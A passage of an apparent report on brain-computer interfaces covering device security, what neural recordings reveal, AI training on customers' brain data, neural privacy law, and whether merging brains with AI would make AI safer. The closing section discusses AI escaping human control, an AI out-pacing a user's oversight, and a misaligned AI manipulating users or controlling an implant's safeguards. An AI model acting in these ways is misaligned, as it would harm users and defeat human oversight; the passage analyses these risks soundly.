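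Bagley and colleagues add that thieves can store encrypted recordings until quantum computers can break the encryption. They recommend encryption designed to resist those computers. This protection matters more for brain recordings than for a cursor command, which is useless to a thief minutes later.

Encryption also no longer protects brain data once a program on the user's computer has decrypted them. *Enhancing the Security & Privacy of Wearable Brain-Computer Interfaces* presents a system that tracks where the data go and blocks unauthorised transfers. The system slows processing by less than 15 per cent. Madhavapeddy acknowledges that this approach protects the software but not the decoder, which will still accept a convincing forgery.

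To authenticate each device, the manufacturer gives it a unique secret key at the factory. The server sends the device a random challenge that only a device with the right key can answer correctly. Some chips can derive the key from tiny variations in their own circuits, so the factory never has to record it. The server must limit each key to its owner's data and commands. Authentication also burdens users, who need a way to connect a replacement phone. Someone who can't speak without the device should not have to pass a telephone identity check to get it working again.

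Software updates need a digital signature, which the device checks before installing them. This stops outsiders from installing their own software, but not an intruder who has stolen the manufacturer's signing key. A signed update can also be faulty, and Cooley notes that even an accidental fault can create a security risk. An attacker may also reinstall an old version that has a valid signature and a known flaw. Users may still need to return to an earlier version after a bad update, so the manufacturer should block an old version only when it finds a security flaw in it, and then release a corrected copy. If the manufacturer goes out of business, somebody else must hold the signing key or the device will receive no more fixes.

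For stimulators, circuits that software cannot override should limit the dose. Separate limits on each setting may not be enough. Suppose a patient receives 3 milliamps in pulses of 60 microseconds, 130 times a second:

3 mA × 60 µs × 130 per second ≈ 23 microcoulombs per second

If the separate limits are 5 milliamps, 120 microseconds and 250 pulses a second, an intruder who sets all three to the maximum delivers 150 microcoulombs per second, more than six times the patient's dose, so the circuit should also limit the charge in each pulse and the total over time. These numbers are invented, and safe values depend on the electrode and the tissue. A tight limit may force a patient to have surgery if their needs later exceed it, and no upper limit protects against an intruder who switches stimulation off.

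An attacker can block a radio link without breaking any encryption, so the device must remain safe even when an attacker chooses the moment the connection fails. If the link drops, a stimulator can switch to fixed settings that a clinician has already tested on that patient. A wheelchair can stop, but if it is crossing a road, moving slowly to the kerb may be safer. An agent in the cloud should stop before its next payment or message if it loses contact with the user. The user should be able to call for help locally, without an internet connection. These safeguards cost money, and they make the system less convenient because every loss of signal interrupts something.

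Emergency access is the hardest compromise. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may need to change or stop stimulation immediately and may not have the patient's password. But an emergency code shared by every hospital would have the same weakness as the sleep mask's login. A safer design would require a reader held against the patient's skin and allow only a few actions, such as switching to the tested fixed settings or turning stimulation off. The device would record each use and alert the patient's own clinic. Someone standing beside the patient could still abuse this access, but they couldn't do it to thousands of people at once. Bagley and colleagues point out that a manufacturer's power to wipe and reinstall software remotely creates a similar risk and therefore needs at least as much protection.

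### Security duties for medical and consumer devices

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that run software and can connect to the internet. A company seeking permission to sell one must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. It must also provide updates and have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. These duties apply to applications to sell a device, not to applications to run a trial. Implants that turn brain activity into speech or cursor movements are still in trials in the United States, so an assessor should ask for the same documents even where section 524B does not require them.

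The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to consider information security when they develop software and to specify protection against unauthorised access. Consumer products come under other laws. Security requirements for internet-connected radio equipment, which includes most wireless headsets, have applied since August 2025. The Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and its main design and update duties are due to apply from December 2027.

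Colarocco argues in *Europe's AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed* that the Cyber Resilience Act covers neural implants but treats them like connected thermostats. The Act excludes products covered by the medical device rules, so this criticism does not apply to medical implants. It is stronger for a consumer sleep mask that stimulates its wearer, because a breach can affect the wearer's body as well as their data.

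The United States has no equivalent federal security standard for consumer headsets. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company whose security practices are unfair or deceptive, but it usually does so after users have been exposed.

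## What neural data reveal and how they can be misused

A company, an employer or an army can misuse brain recordings without stealing them. How much it can learn from them depends on the sensor, the training data it has, and whether the person must cooperate.

| What someone could infer | Recording | Accuracy | Training and cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | EEG cap, 20 electrodes | 90.8 per cent among 54 people | A named recording from an earlier session |
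| Sleep stage | Muse headband | 88 to 96 per cent agreement with laboratory equipment | The person wears it overnight |
| Age | Muse headband | Within about 7 years on average | A recording at rest |
| Satisfaction with a picture | EEG | 80.7 per cent | Willing volunteers in a laboratory |
| Seizures | Clinical EEG | 9 out of 10 detected | A model adapted with the clinic's own recordings |
| Sentences a person is typing | MEG scanner | 61 per cent of words | About ten hours of typing per person |
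| Stories a person is hearing | fMRI scanner | Paraphrases | About 16 hours of scans per person, and cooperation |
| Sentences imagined on request | Implant in motor cortex | Word error rate of 26 to 54 per cent | Up to an hour of imagined speech, plus earlier attempts to speak |
| Free-flowing thought | Implant in motor cortex | Some numbers and words, no intelligible sentences | A decoder already fitted to the person |

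### Identity, sleep and health

EEG recordings can identify people. Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, tested this on 54 people who had each attended two recording sessions. For each short recording, a program can calculate the strength of each of its 20 signals and how closely each of the 190 pairs of signals rises and falls together. These 210 numbers cluster around an average that differs between people and changes little between sessions. After training on the first session, the best program matched 90.8 per cent of recordings from the second to the right person, compared with 1.85 per cent expected from guessing.

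This kind of matching needs an earlier recording with a name attached, so an EEG can't identify a stranger without one. But a headset company has recordings linked to its customers' accounts. In *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) ask whether such a company could recognise a customer in an anonymous archive of epilepsy patients, and so learn that the customer has epilepsy. Researchers have carried out related attacks on brain-scan and EEG models, though not yet on brain foundation models. A company with half a million customers would face many more possible false matches than a study of 54 people.

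Muhaimin and Nagarajan propose altering recordings before release. Their method moves each person's cluster to a shared average and evens out how widely the recordings spread around it. The best of the five programs tested then identified only 9.9 per cent of recordings correctly, while a decoder of imagined movements lost just 2.1 percentage points of accuracy. That is a good trade for researchers who share data, but all five programs relied on the same kind of measurements, so an attacker who used different ones might do better.

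Sharing a model's output instead of the recording also leaves some personal information exposed. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) examined embeddings, the lists of numbers a model produces from a recording, from three EEG foundation models. A simple program could use them to partly estimate how strong each frequency had been in a new person's EEG. The leak was sometimes small, but none of the defences Tai tried removed it while keeping the embeddings useful. Tai did not recover original recordings or identify strangers, but the balance of frequencies helps show whether someone is drowsy or asleep, so embeddings can't simply be treated as anonymous.

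Sleep is relatively easy to detect because its stages produce large, distinctive waves. Cumulus Neuroscience (2026), which uses Muse headbands in drug trials, puts their agreement with laboratory recordings at 88 to 96 per cent. Muse can also estimate age. In July 2026, Muse's *Neue Analyse zeigt* put the average error at about 7 years for estimates based only on resting brain waves. In October, Muse announced a version with an error of about 3.8 years that also uses four short tests of memory, speed and attention, so some of the improvement may come from the tests.

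Inferences about attention and emotion are harder to verify. According to Military Times' *AI-powered military neurotech* (2026), Neurable's headphones compare the wearer's EEG with patterns that accompanied fast, accurate work, then suggest a break when attention seems to be fading. The company can at least check its attention score against performance on a task. Emotion researchers usually rely on what people report feeling or on which film clip they were watching. A model trained on neural data labelled by film clip may learn to recognise the clip instead of the feeling.

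Clinical recordings reveal more about health. Hanley and colleagues report that the BrainWave model needed only five labelled examples to learn to detect early Alzheimer's disease. The start-up Piramidal trained a model on more than 4 million hours of EEG, and its seizure detector found nine out of ten seizures in a pilot study, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*. These results don't transfer directly to consumer headsets, which usually have one to six electrodes, compared with 19 to 25 in a clinic.

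Even an accurate test can mislead an insurer or employer when the illness is rare. Suppose 20 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a headset detects 90 per cent of them but also flags 10 per cent of healthy people. It flags 18 people who have the disease and 98 who don't, so only 16 per cent of its warnings are right. A doctor would order further tests, but a company that quietly turned away everyone flagged would harm mostly healthy people, who might never find out why they were rejected.

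### Language and inner speech

Decoding language from outside the skull still requires the person's cooperation. Tang and colleagues' fMRI decoder failed when people silently counted or told themselves a different story. The second version of Brain2Qwerty, the MEG decoder, raised word accuracy from 40 to 61 per cent, but only for sentences that people were typing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans*, the San Francisco start-up Conduit says it has collected about 10,000 hours of recordings from thousands of people to train "thought-to-text" models, though a large dataset doesn't show that the decoding works.

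Implants come closer to revealing private language. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) examines inner speech, the words a person says silently to themselves, in four people with implants. Three could speak only unintelligibly, and the fourth could move only his eyes. In the simplest test, participants tried to say, imagined saying, heard or read seven short words. For one woman, T12, a decoder recognised 97.9 per cent of the words she tried to say and 72.6 per cent of those she imagined saying, compared with 14.3 per cent for guessing. For another woman, T16, it recognised 92.1 per cent of the words she heard and 80 per cent of those she tried to say.

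Imagining a word produced much the same pattern of brain activity as trying to say it, but weaker. Because of this overlap, a decoder could turn three participants' imagined sentences into text in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, word error rates ranged from 14 to 33 per cent. Two of the participants also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates of 26 to 54 per cent. All three preferred imagining speech to attempting it because it took less effort, so developers have a good reason to build devices designed to decode imagined speech.

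The privacy problem is that a decoder could pick up inner speech the user never meant to share. Kunz and colleagues found that a decoder trained only on attempted speech decoded imagined sentences better than chance. They then gave participants tasks that might prompt inner speech without instructing them to use it.

In one task, T12 memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. Before she moved, the researchers could decode the direction of each arrow from activity in a speech area. They could not do this when she had to remember only one arrow, or when she memorised a drawing of the same kind of path. The decoder was therefore probably picking up her silent repetition of "up, right, up" rather than her plan to move her hand. The effect was weaker in T16.

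In another task, two participants counted shapes of a particular colour, with between 10 and 20 to find. The researchers limited the decoder to numbers and used a language model that ignored the order in which numbers usually come. The decoded numbers still rose as the participants counted, so the order came from their brain activity and not from the language model. With the ordinary large-vocabulary language model, the decoder missed most of the counting, producing an average of only 0.45 numbers per trial for one participant and 2.0 for the other.

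Participants also answered prompts silently, for example by thinking of a favourite film quote. The decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the text was gibberish, and the researchers did not decode complete, intelligible sentences of free thought. They chose not to publish the text, partly because they couldn't tell whether it reflected what participants had thought. These results rule out effortless mind-reading with this method, but they show that a speech implant can pick up private words.

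Implants outside the motor cortex may reveal other kinds of thought. Scientific American reports that Richard Andersen's group at the California Institute of Technology decoded a very small vocabulary of inner speech from two people's parietal cortex. While a person with an implant there played blackjack, some neurons responded to the value of each card, others to the running total, and still others when the player decided whether to take another card. A privacy rule written for motor implants might not cover this information.

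### Keeping private words out of the output

Kunz and colleagues found a signal that separates trying to speak from imagining speech. They averaged the brain activity for all seven words in each condition and took the difference:

motor intent = average activity when attempting − average activity when imagining

Neural activity further in this direction suggests that the person is trying to speak. When the researchers removed this signal from the recordings, a decoder still recognised most words but more often confused attempted words with imagined ones. The man who could move only his eyes also had the signal, so it doesn't depend on mouth movement.

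This makes a fairly simple safeguard possible. The researchers trained a decoder on attempted sentences with their usual labels and on imagined sentences labelled as silence. In tests on stored recordings, it still decoded attempted speech well and produced very little from inner speech, but the researchers haven't yet tested it in live use. Training it to ignore imagined sentences also doesn't guarantee that it would ignore words the user hears or reads. Given T16's results, an assessor should check this, because a device could otherwise pick up a visitor's words.

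That safeguard can't protect someone who wants to communicate through inner speech. For them, Kunz and colleagues proposed a silent password, an imagined keyword that unlocks the decoder. In live tests with T12, the system correctly detected whether the keyword was present 98.75 per cent of the time, equivalent to one mistake in 80 attempts. This is promising, but a short test can't show how often ordinary thoughts would unlock the device over a full day. The keyword also controls only the device's output. Unless the system stops recording or deletes the data while it is locked, someone could decode the stored signal later.

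### Customers' recordings as training data

In November 2026 the journal Science published a year-long investigation into companies that sell brain-recording devices. Interaxon, the Canadian maker of Muse, confirmed that it had trained an AI model on about 50,000 hours of customers' EEG, as Mediafax's *Dispozitivele care monitorizează creierul sunt folosite pentru antrenarea AI, fără știrea utilizatorilor* reports. Its privacy policy had not explicitly mentioned this use. Adnan Jinnah had worn a Muse headband for several years to track his sleep, unaware that his recordings might have helped train a model.

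Interaxon changed its policy after Science asked about it, and its marketing chief agreed that the company should tell users explicitly. The company says it removed names, email addresses and similar details before training. Emotiv, which trains a model partly on recordings from customers who use its high-end headsets, also updated its policy and now says it uses such data only if customers opt in. But users notified in 2026 have no choice about training that has already happened.

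The amount of data Interaxon used is less clear. Liberal.gr's *Muse* reported in 2025 that the company had trained a model on more than a billion minutes of recordings, or about 17 million hours. That is over 300 times the figure Interaxon later gave Science. The larger number may be the total the company had collected. If so, the difference could shrink, because Interaxon told Science that it wants to use as much of the eligible data as possible.

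Science also examined the privacy policies of 57 companies. Four had none, and 11 had policies that covered only visitors to their websites, so about a quarter had no policy on recordings from their devices. More than two-thirds explicitly allowed the transfer of data in a corporate deal without users' consent, according to Tom's Hardware. A customer who trusts a small company with years of sleep recordings may have no say in which company later buys them.

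An earlier review, *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024), found similar weaknesses among 30 consumer companies. It was written for the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of the brain. According to ZME Science's summary, *Your Brain Data May be Up For Sale and It's Totally Legal*, 29 of the 30 collected data with almost no restrictions, and fewer than half let users delete it. The two reviews covered different companies and questions, so they can't show whether the industry has improved. A policy also sets out what a company may do, which can be much more than it actually does.

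Patients' recordings can also be reused for unrelated purposes. The Temple University Hospital archive contains EEG from more than 14,000 patients, collected in the early 2000s, and developers have used it to train several brain foundation models. Emotiv combined the archive with its own data, and another company, Neurosity, used it to build a model that anyone can download. Hanley and colleagues point out that labels once limited such reuse, because an archive labelled for seizures was mostly useful for detecting seizures. A foundation model can be trained without labels, and somebody else can later adapt it to monitor office workers' stress.

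Research consent forms often allow broad future use, and a strict rule against reuse would hold back work that could help patients. But a patient who agreed to epilepsy research 20 years ago did not knowingly agree to workplace monitoring. Hanley and colleagues recommend that developers check the original terms and, when they combine datasets, follow the strictest ones for now. For new recordings, they want participants to be told plainly on the consent form that the data may be used to train general-purpose models with commercial uses. That seems a reasonable minimum, although it can't cover uses that nobody has thought of yet.

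Companies can also obtain people's agreement by paying them. Mediafax reports that a Chinese company, MATRIX, is developing a platform that would let people sell access to their sleep data, including to AI developers. Selling would at least make the exchange visible to users. However, people with little money may feel pressured to accept, and they can't take the data back if a later model reveals more than they expected.

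### Why a trained model cannot easily forget someone

Deleting a recording from a company's server doesn't undo its effect on a model that has already learned from it. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, and each adjustment starts from the result of the previous one. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and moves it halfway towards each recording's value, x:

new w = w + 0.5 × (x − w)

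If the weight w starts at 0 and the recordings have values of 8, 4 and 6, w becomes 4, stays at 4, and ends at 5. Without the first recording, w would have gone from 0 to 2 and then to 4. Deleting the file that contained the 8 leaves w at 5.

An engineer could correct this model by subtracting 1 because its rule is so simple. A large network has millions of weights, and each recording's effect on them depends in a complicated way on all the earlier adjustments. The only sure way to remove someone's influence is usually to retrain the model without their data, which is expensive and doesn't change copies that other people have already downloaded.

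Developers can prepare for deletion requests by, for example, dividing users among 20 smaller models and combining the models' answers. If one user withdrew, the developers would have to retrain only the model that had used that person's recordings, but each model would learn from less data. Developers can also try to adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the recordings, but it is hard to prove that this has worked. One test measures how well an attacker can tell which recordings a model trained on. In Tai's experiments, such a test scored between 0.5 and 0.7, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The same embeddings still revealed other traits, so a model can do well on this test and still retain personal information.

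Regulators can order a company to delete AI models as well as files. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models that it had built from users' pictures. Deleting a brain model would remove the influence of everyone's data at once, along with any benefit the model provided. Hanley and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model could reproduce parts of its training recordings, as language models sometimes do with text, though nobody has shown this for brain foundation models.

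### Advertisers, employers, interrogators and armies

Market researchers already record volunteers' EEG while they watch advertisements, and Emotiv sells products for this purpose. A greater fear is that a company could use a customer's own headset to record reactions to everything on their screen. This is technically plausible, because a person's EEG changes within hundreds of milliseconds of seeing something. In 2012 Martinovic and colleagues showed people pictures of bank cards, PIN digits and faces, and used their EEG responses to narrow down private facts about them. But the signals were weak, and the researchers had to repeat the pictures many times. An advertiser can usually learn more from a person's purchases.

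An essay in Scientific American describes train drivers on the Beijing–Shanghai railway who wear brain sensors throughout the working day, and reports of Chinese employees sent home because of their readings. Safety is a good reason to detect drowsiness in a train driver, but not to measure an office worker's boredom. An employee who could lose a job by refusing has little freedom to consent, so an employer should first show that the sensor prevents accidents better than rest rules or a simple reaction test would. The employer should also not use the readings to decide pay or promotion.

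Police have used EEG too. In 2008 an Indian court convicted a woman of murder partly because of a test that supposedly showed she remembered the crime. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that investigators may not force such tests on anyone. The tests look for a response to familiar details, but a suspect may know a detail from the news or from earlier questioning. There is no documented case of interrogators using an inner-speech decoder, though some people fear it. This would require brain surgery, and an unwilling suspect could refuse to imagine the sentences needed to train the decoder.

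The best-documented military case is a $1.2 million US Air Force project with Neurable. Researchers plan to compare EEG readings with performance on tasks such as memory tests, with and without sleep deprivation. They then plan to use headsets to warn service members when their brain activity suggests they are tiring. Military Times reports that the company expects to finish development within about two years. The project aims to assess fitness for duty and doesn't involve reading thoughts. James Giordano, a neuroethicist at the National Defense University, warned in a personal capacity that forced use of such devices could become a way to control behaviour. He wants service members to be able to refuse without penalty, which may be difficult because they are expected to follow orders.

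Hunterbrook Media alleges that BrainCo, the maker of FocusCalm, received money for almost a decade from the Chinese government and bodies linked to it, including a military contractor under sanctions. The alleged funding is a reason to ask who can see consumers' recordings, but it doesn't prove that anyone in the Chinese state or army has used them.

### Do neural data need special protection?

Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University and co-founder of the Neurorights Foundation, argues that neural data are unusually intimate because all thought and feeling depend on brain activity. He has campaigned for "neurorights", new human rights that would protect mental privacy, identity and free will. Nita Farahany argues for "cognitive liberty", a right to self-determination over one's own mind.

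ZME Science reports a more practical argument from Stephen Damianos, who runs the foundation. If someone searched his flat, he would know what they could and couldn't find, but nobody can tell the buyer of a headset what software might one day extract from a recording made today. This is a strong reason to limit how long companies keep raw data. It also applies to stored DNA and voice recordings, so it doesn't by itself make the brain a special case.

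Anna Wexler, who studies the ethics of consumer neurotechnology at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that neural data reveal little that other data do not. She is largely right about today's headbands. A phone already shows roughly when its owner went to bed, and a search history can reveal an illness or a political opinion far more directly than a headband's four electrodes can. Her argument is much weaker for implants, because T12's phone would have held no trace of the three directions T12 silently repeated.

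An experiment could settle much of this disagreement by measuring what EEG adds to data a company already has:

gain from EEG = accuracy with other data and EEG − accuracy with other data alone

If phone data identified tired people 80 per cent of the time and adding EEG raised this to 82 per cent, a special rule for EEG would protect very little. A rise from 60 to 85 per cent would support Yuste's case for such a rule. How much EEG adds could easily differ between tiredness, illness and emotion, and it will change as decoders improve.

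Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar at the University of Hamburg, objects to neurorights on other grounds. He accepts that neurotechnology can threaten people, but argues that existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and mental integrity suffice, and that adding vaguely defined new ones could weaken the whole system of human rights. According to Mindwise, Lorena Flórez Rojas also questions whether brain data need different treatment from other health data. Someone trying to get recordings back from a headset company needs precise rules on consent and deletion. Supporters of neurorights can point out that broad existing rights give that person little help, but a legislature can pass such rules without creating a new human right.

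According to Scientific American, Farahany and Marcello Ienca also fear that if laws protect only raw recordings, companies could still sell conclusions about a person's mental health or politics drawn from neural data combined with other information. A law that covers the conclusions would treat a boredom score the same way whether it came from EEG, a camera or typing speed, which seems the better approach for consumer products. Raw recordings from implants justify stricter rules because they already contain some private speech, and future decoders may extract more from them.

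### What data laws cover in late 2026

At least four US states have added neural data to their privacy laws. Their definitions differ enough that the law can treat the same headset differently from one state to another.

| Law | What it protects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, since August 2024 | Recordings from the brain and other nerves; companies need consent | Recordings that nobody uses or intends to use for identification; employees |
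| California, since January 2025 | Recordings from the brain and other nerves, including employees' | Prior consent: people can only limit some uses afterwards; many small companies |
| Montana, since October 2025 | Data from neurotechnology, under a genetic privacy law that requires express consent | Physical effects of nerve activity, such as pupil size and breathing |
| Connecticut, since July 2026 | Recordings from the brain and spinal cord; companies need consent | Signals from other nerves; employees |
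| EU data protection law, since 2018 | All personal data, with stricter rules for health data and some other kinds | No separate category for neural data |
| Chile's constitution, since 2021 | Brain activity and information obtained from it | Detailed rules, which it leaves to legislation |

Colorado's focus on identification leaves a serious gap. A company that uses EEG to score sleep or attention can argue that it isn't trying to identify anyone, even though Muhaimin and Nagarajan's results suggest that the recording could identify the wearer. State privacy laws also generally exempt data that a company has stripped of identifying details and can't reasonably link to a person. Removing names from EEG data may not meet that condition, but a regulator or court would have to decide. Colorado and Connecticut also exclude employees, who may find it hardest to refuse a headset.

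Federal law does little to fill these gaps. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to healthcare providers and insurers but not to most makers of apps and consumer wearables. In September 2025, three senators introduced the MIND Act, which would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how the law should protect neural data and related data, such as eye movements and heart rate, that can reveal a person's mental state. The Act is still only a proposal, and passing it would not give users new rights over their recordings.

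European law is broader and covers all personal data. A company needs a legal basis to use such data, must tell people what it is for, and must often delete it on request. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive fact, such as a person's sexual orientation, can also receive the stricter protection. This partly answers Ienca and Farahany's objection. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2024) counts headbands, visors and glasses as neurotechnology, as well as implants. But a score for boredom or focus may not count as health data, in which case only the general rules apply. The EU AI Act separately limits emotion recognition at work.

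Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to give special protection to brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought an Emotiv headset and sued the company. He couldn't export his own recordings with a free account, and Emotiv's terms allowed it to keep anonymised data for research even after he closed the account. Emotiv replied that he had accepted those terms. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled for Girardi, holding that Emotiv needed his specific consent to use his data for research. It ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. The case concerned stored recordings, so the court did not have to decide what Emotiv would have to do if it had already trained a model on them.

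## Whether joining brains to AI would make advanced AI safer

Some people who build and fund brain implants believe that connecting brains to AI would reduce a much larger danger than any described so far. They fear that AI systems will become far more capable than people and escape human control, and hope that people who merge with AI could keep up. If they are right, society might reasonably accept more risk from an implant than its medical benefits alone would justify.

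### The case for merging

Kennedy (2014) made an early version of the argument in *Brain-machine interfaces as a challenge to the “moment of singularity”*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted a "singularity", the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence. Kennedy proposed that a hybrid of brain and AI, with unlimited memory and calculating power, would prevent that moment.

Martins and colleagues argue that their brain/cloud interface could offset the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human ability at most tasks. They give the idea two short paragraphs and don't explain how a connected brain would restrain a dangerous AI. Their paper opens with Kurzweil's 2014 prediction that nanobots will link the brain to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud. In September 2026 Kurzweil joined Subsense, a start-up whose planned interface uses nanoparticles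 that people would snort, according to Oreskovic (2026), *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*.

Elon Musk has compared humanity's possible future to that of gorillas, which humans, as the cleverer primate, have confined to small habitats and zoos. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him as wanting Neuralink to achieve "symbiosis" with AI and to spread intelligence widely. In 2024 he gave bandwidth as the reason, saying in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* that if an AI communicates at terabits per second and a person at bits per second, the AI will find talking to the person "like talking to a tree".

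Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2017 that merging with AI was "probably our best-case scenario", according to the Center for Genetics and Society. The Nation (2026) contrasts this with his May 2026 post, which said that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people, not entities that replace them. The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix urged people to "eat the AI" in his TED 2026 talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*. He argued that AI that stays separate will keep getting smarter and cheaper until it replaces people, according to Recall's summary of the talk, *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026).

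The companies' stated aims are more modest. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) explains that OpenAI is funding the BCI company, which Altman co-founded, because it expects BCIs to make AI more natural to use. It doesn't claim that BCIs will make AI less dangerous. Alex Blania, another co-founder, told Core Memory in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* that the device matters as much as AGI because it would make AI meaningful to people, a hope that concerns human experience more than survival.

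Merging brains with AI would make AI safer only if people needed a faster connection to keep pace with AI, a brain link provided it, and the extra speed gave them control over AI. The link would also have to arrive before dangerous AI does, and enough people would have to accept it.

### Is the connection the bottleneck?

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements of how much information human behaviour conveys, counting only differences that matter to the task. An expert typist writes 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

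2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

A professional player of the computer game StarCraft also manages about 10 bits per second. Some estimates are higher, such as 28 to 45 for reading, but all are far below the speed of a home internet connection.

The limit also appears when finger speed isn't a factor. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, competitors study the cube first and then solve it without looking. One record holder studied a cube with roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second for perception alone. The game Twenty Questions gives a rough figure for thought. A player can pick one of about a million things (20 bits) in a few seconds, which is at most 10 bits per second.

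If thinking is this slow, a faster link saves only the time people spend sending their thoughts. Suppose someone works out a message of b bits at 10 bits per second and then sends it at a rate R:

time = b/10 + b/R

If a person takes 10 seconds to think of a 100-bit instruction and then types it at 10 bits per second, the whole task takes 20 seconds. An infinitely fast link would remove only the 10 seconds of typing, so it could at best double the person's speed. The real gain would be smaller because people think while they type.

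Musk points out that people's output averages less than one bit per second over a whole day. But even at one bit per second, a day's output would be 86,400 bits, which an expert typist could send in 2.4 hours. The low average mostly reflects how little of the day people spend communicating, and a faster connection wouldn't change that.

Musk has a better argument about language, which is that a speaker compresses an idea into a few syllables that the listener must reconstruct, so much of the idea may be lost. The brain certainly contains far more information than speech conveys. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second. Nobody has shown, however, that an AI could recover the missing parts of an idea from all this activity. Musk also concedes that compressing an idea helps people work out what is essential in it.

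The same doubt applies to information going into the brain. The optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits per second, but behaviour uses about ten of them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that brains are limited by how fast they extract meaning, not by how fast data arrive. He thought healthy people could get most of an implant's benefits from ordinary devices, without surgery.

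Zheng and Meister's figure covers only tasks with a recognisable right answer, so it isn't a proven limit on all thought. It also doesn't weaken the case for medical implants, because the connection is the bottleneck for people who can't move or speak.

### What a link can carry

The typing formula gives a rough comparison between speech decoders and ordinary communication. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* puts the speed of most existing aids for people with severe speech or movement disorders at 10 to 15 words a minute.

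| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Existing communication aids | About 1 |
| Casey Harrell's speech decoder, silent speech | About 4 |
| Expert typing | About 10 |
| Neuralink's cursor record | 11.32 |
| Clear speech to an audience | About 13 |
| Musk's 2024 forecast for about 2029 | 1,000,000 |

The speech figures don't account for decoding errors, and the cursor figure comes from a different kind of test. Even so, the best implants have only matched the range of a healthy person using a keyboard or mouse. To meet Musk's forecast by August 2029, Neuralink would have to double its record about every two months. Even then, people would still be a million times slower than the terabit AI in his comparison.

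Recording more of the brain is a more plausible goal than communicating at a megabit per second. Merge Labs hopes to use ultrasound, which can reach most of the brain and resolve details of about 100 microns. Martins and colleagues put the density of the cortex at 44 million neurons per cubic centimetre, so a cube 100 microns wide contains about 44 neurons. The company wants to add proteins that make neurons easier for ultrasound to detect, but Core Memory notes that no current gene therapy could spread them widely enough through the brain. Even a perfect recording would not make the person decide any faster.

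### Does speed bring control?

A faster connection delivers instructions sooner, but it doesn't make an AI follow them. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a minute and its user can check 10 of them. A link that doubled the user's speed would let them check 20, but the AI could cancel that gain by making decisions twice as fast. Researchers could test the benefit of a faster link without surgery by giving healthy people slower and faster ways to instruct an agent and running the planted-error test described earlier.

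Kurzweil's version partly avoids this problem, because the person would do some of their thinking with the synthetic neocortex. But the AI would then do most of the fast thinking, and somebody would still have to ensure that it pursued the person's goals, which is the alignment problem that merging was meant to solve.

Musk answers this by comparing AI to a layer of the brain. He describes the cortex, which plans and reasons, as much smarter than the limbic system, a set of brain regions involved in emotion and basic drives. Yet he says the cortex works largely to satisfy those drives. In his view, phones and computers already form a third layer that serves both, and a benign AI might do the same.

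The example shows that a more intelligent system can serve a simpler one, but it doesn't show that connecting two systems makes one serve the other. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in bodies that survived or died as a whole. A company's AI could keep running after its user died, even if an implant had connected them.

Phoenix draws on an older merger, in which one cell absorbed another and the absorbed cell became the mitochondrion, which supplies complex cells with energy. Mitochondria have since lost most of their genes and can't live independently. This history gives no reason to think that people, rather than AI, would be the host if the two merged.

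### A more direct route to the user

The main objection is that a link gives a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its user's, better access to the person it might try to influence. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* considers this the most worrying long-term risk of links that both read and stimulate the brain. It cites the view that manipulation works by exploiting an informational advantage that the target can't detect, and a decoder that tracks someone's reactions would provide one. The essay also claims that no practical obstacles separate treating mood from "nudging", which goes too far because present stimulators have few settings and their effects on mood are hard to predict.

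The brain/cloud interface would remove many of those obstacles. Martins and colleagues envisage signals that a user couldn't distinguish from real sensations. During virtual experiences, the robots might also block the brain's commands to the limbs, mouth and eyes. These features are meant for immersive virtual reality, but an AI that took control of the system could leave someone unable to tell what was real or to ask for help. Martins and colleagues also propose safeguards, such as automatic disconnection when shared pain passes a threshold, but these would be useless if the hostile AI controlled them.

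Supporters can reply that a link doesn't have to allow all this.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What an AI could still do | What the merger loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link only reads the brain | Direct stimulation | Use decoded reactions to choose more persuasive words or pictures | Knowledge and sensations sent into the brain |
| Decoding happens on the user's device | A remote AI receiving raw recordings | Influence the user through its replies | Direct contact between the brain and the most powerful models |
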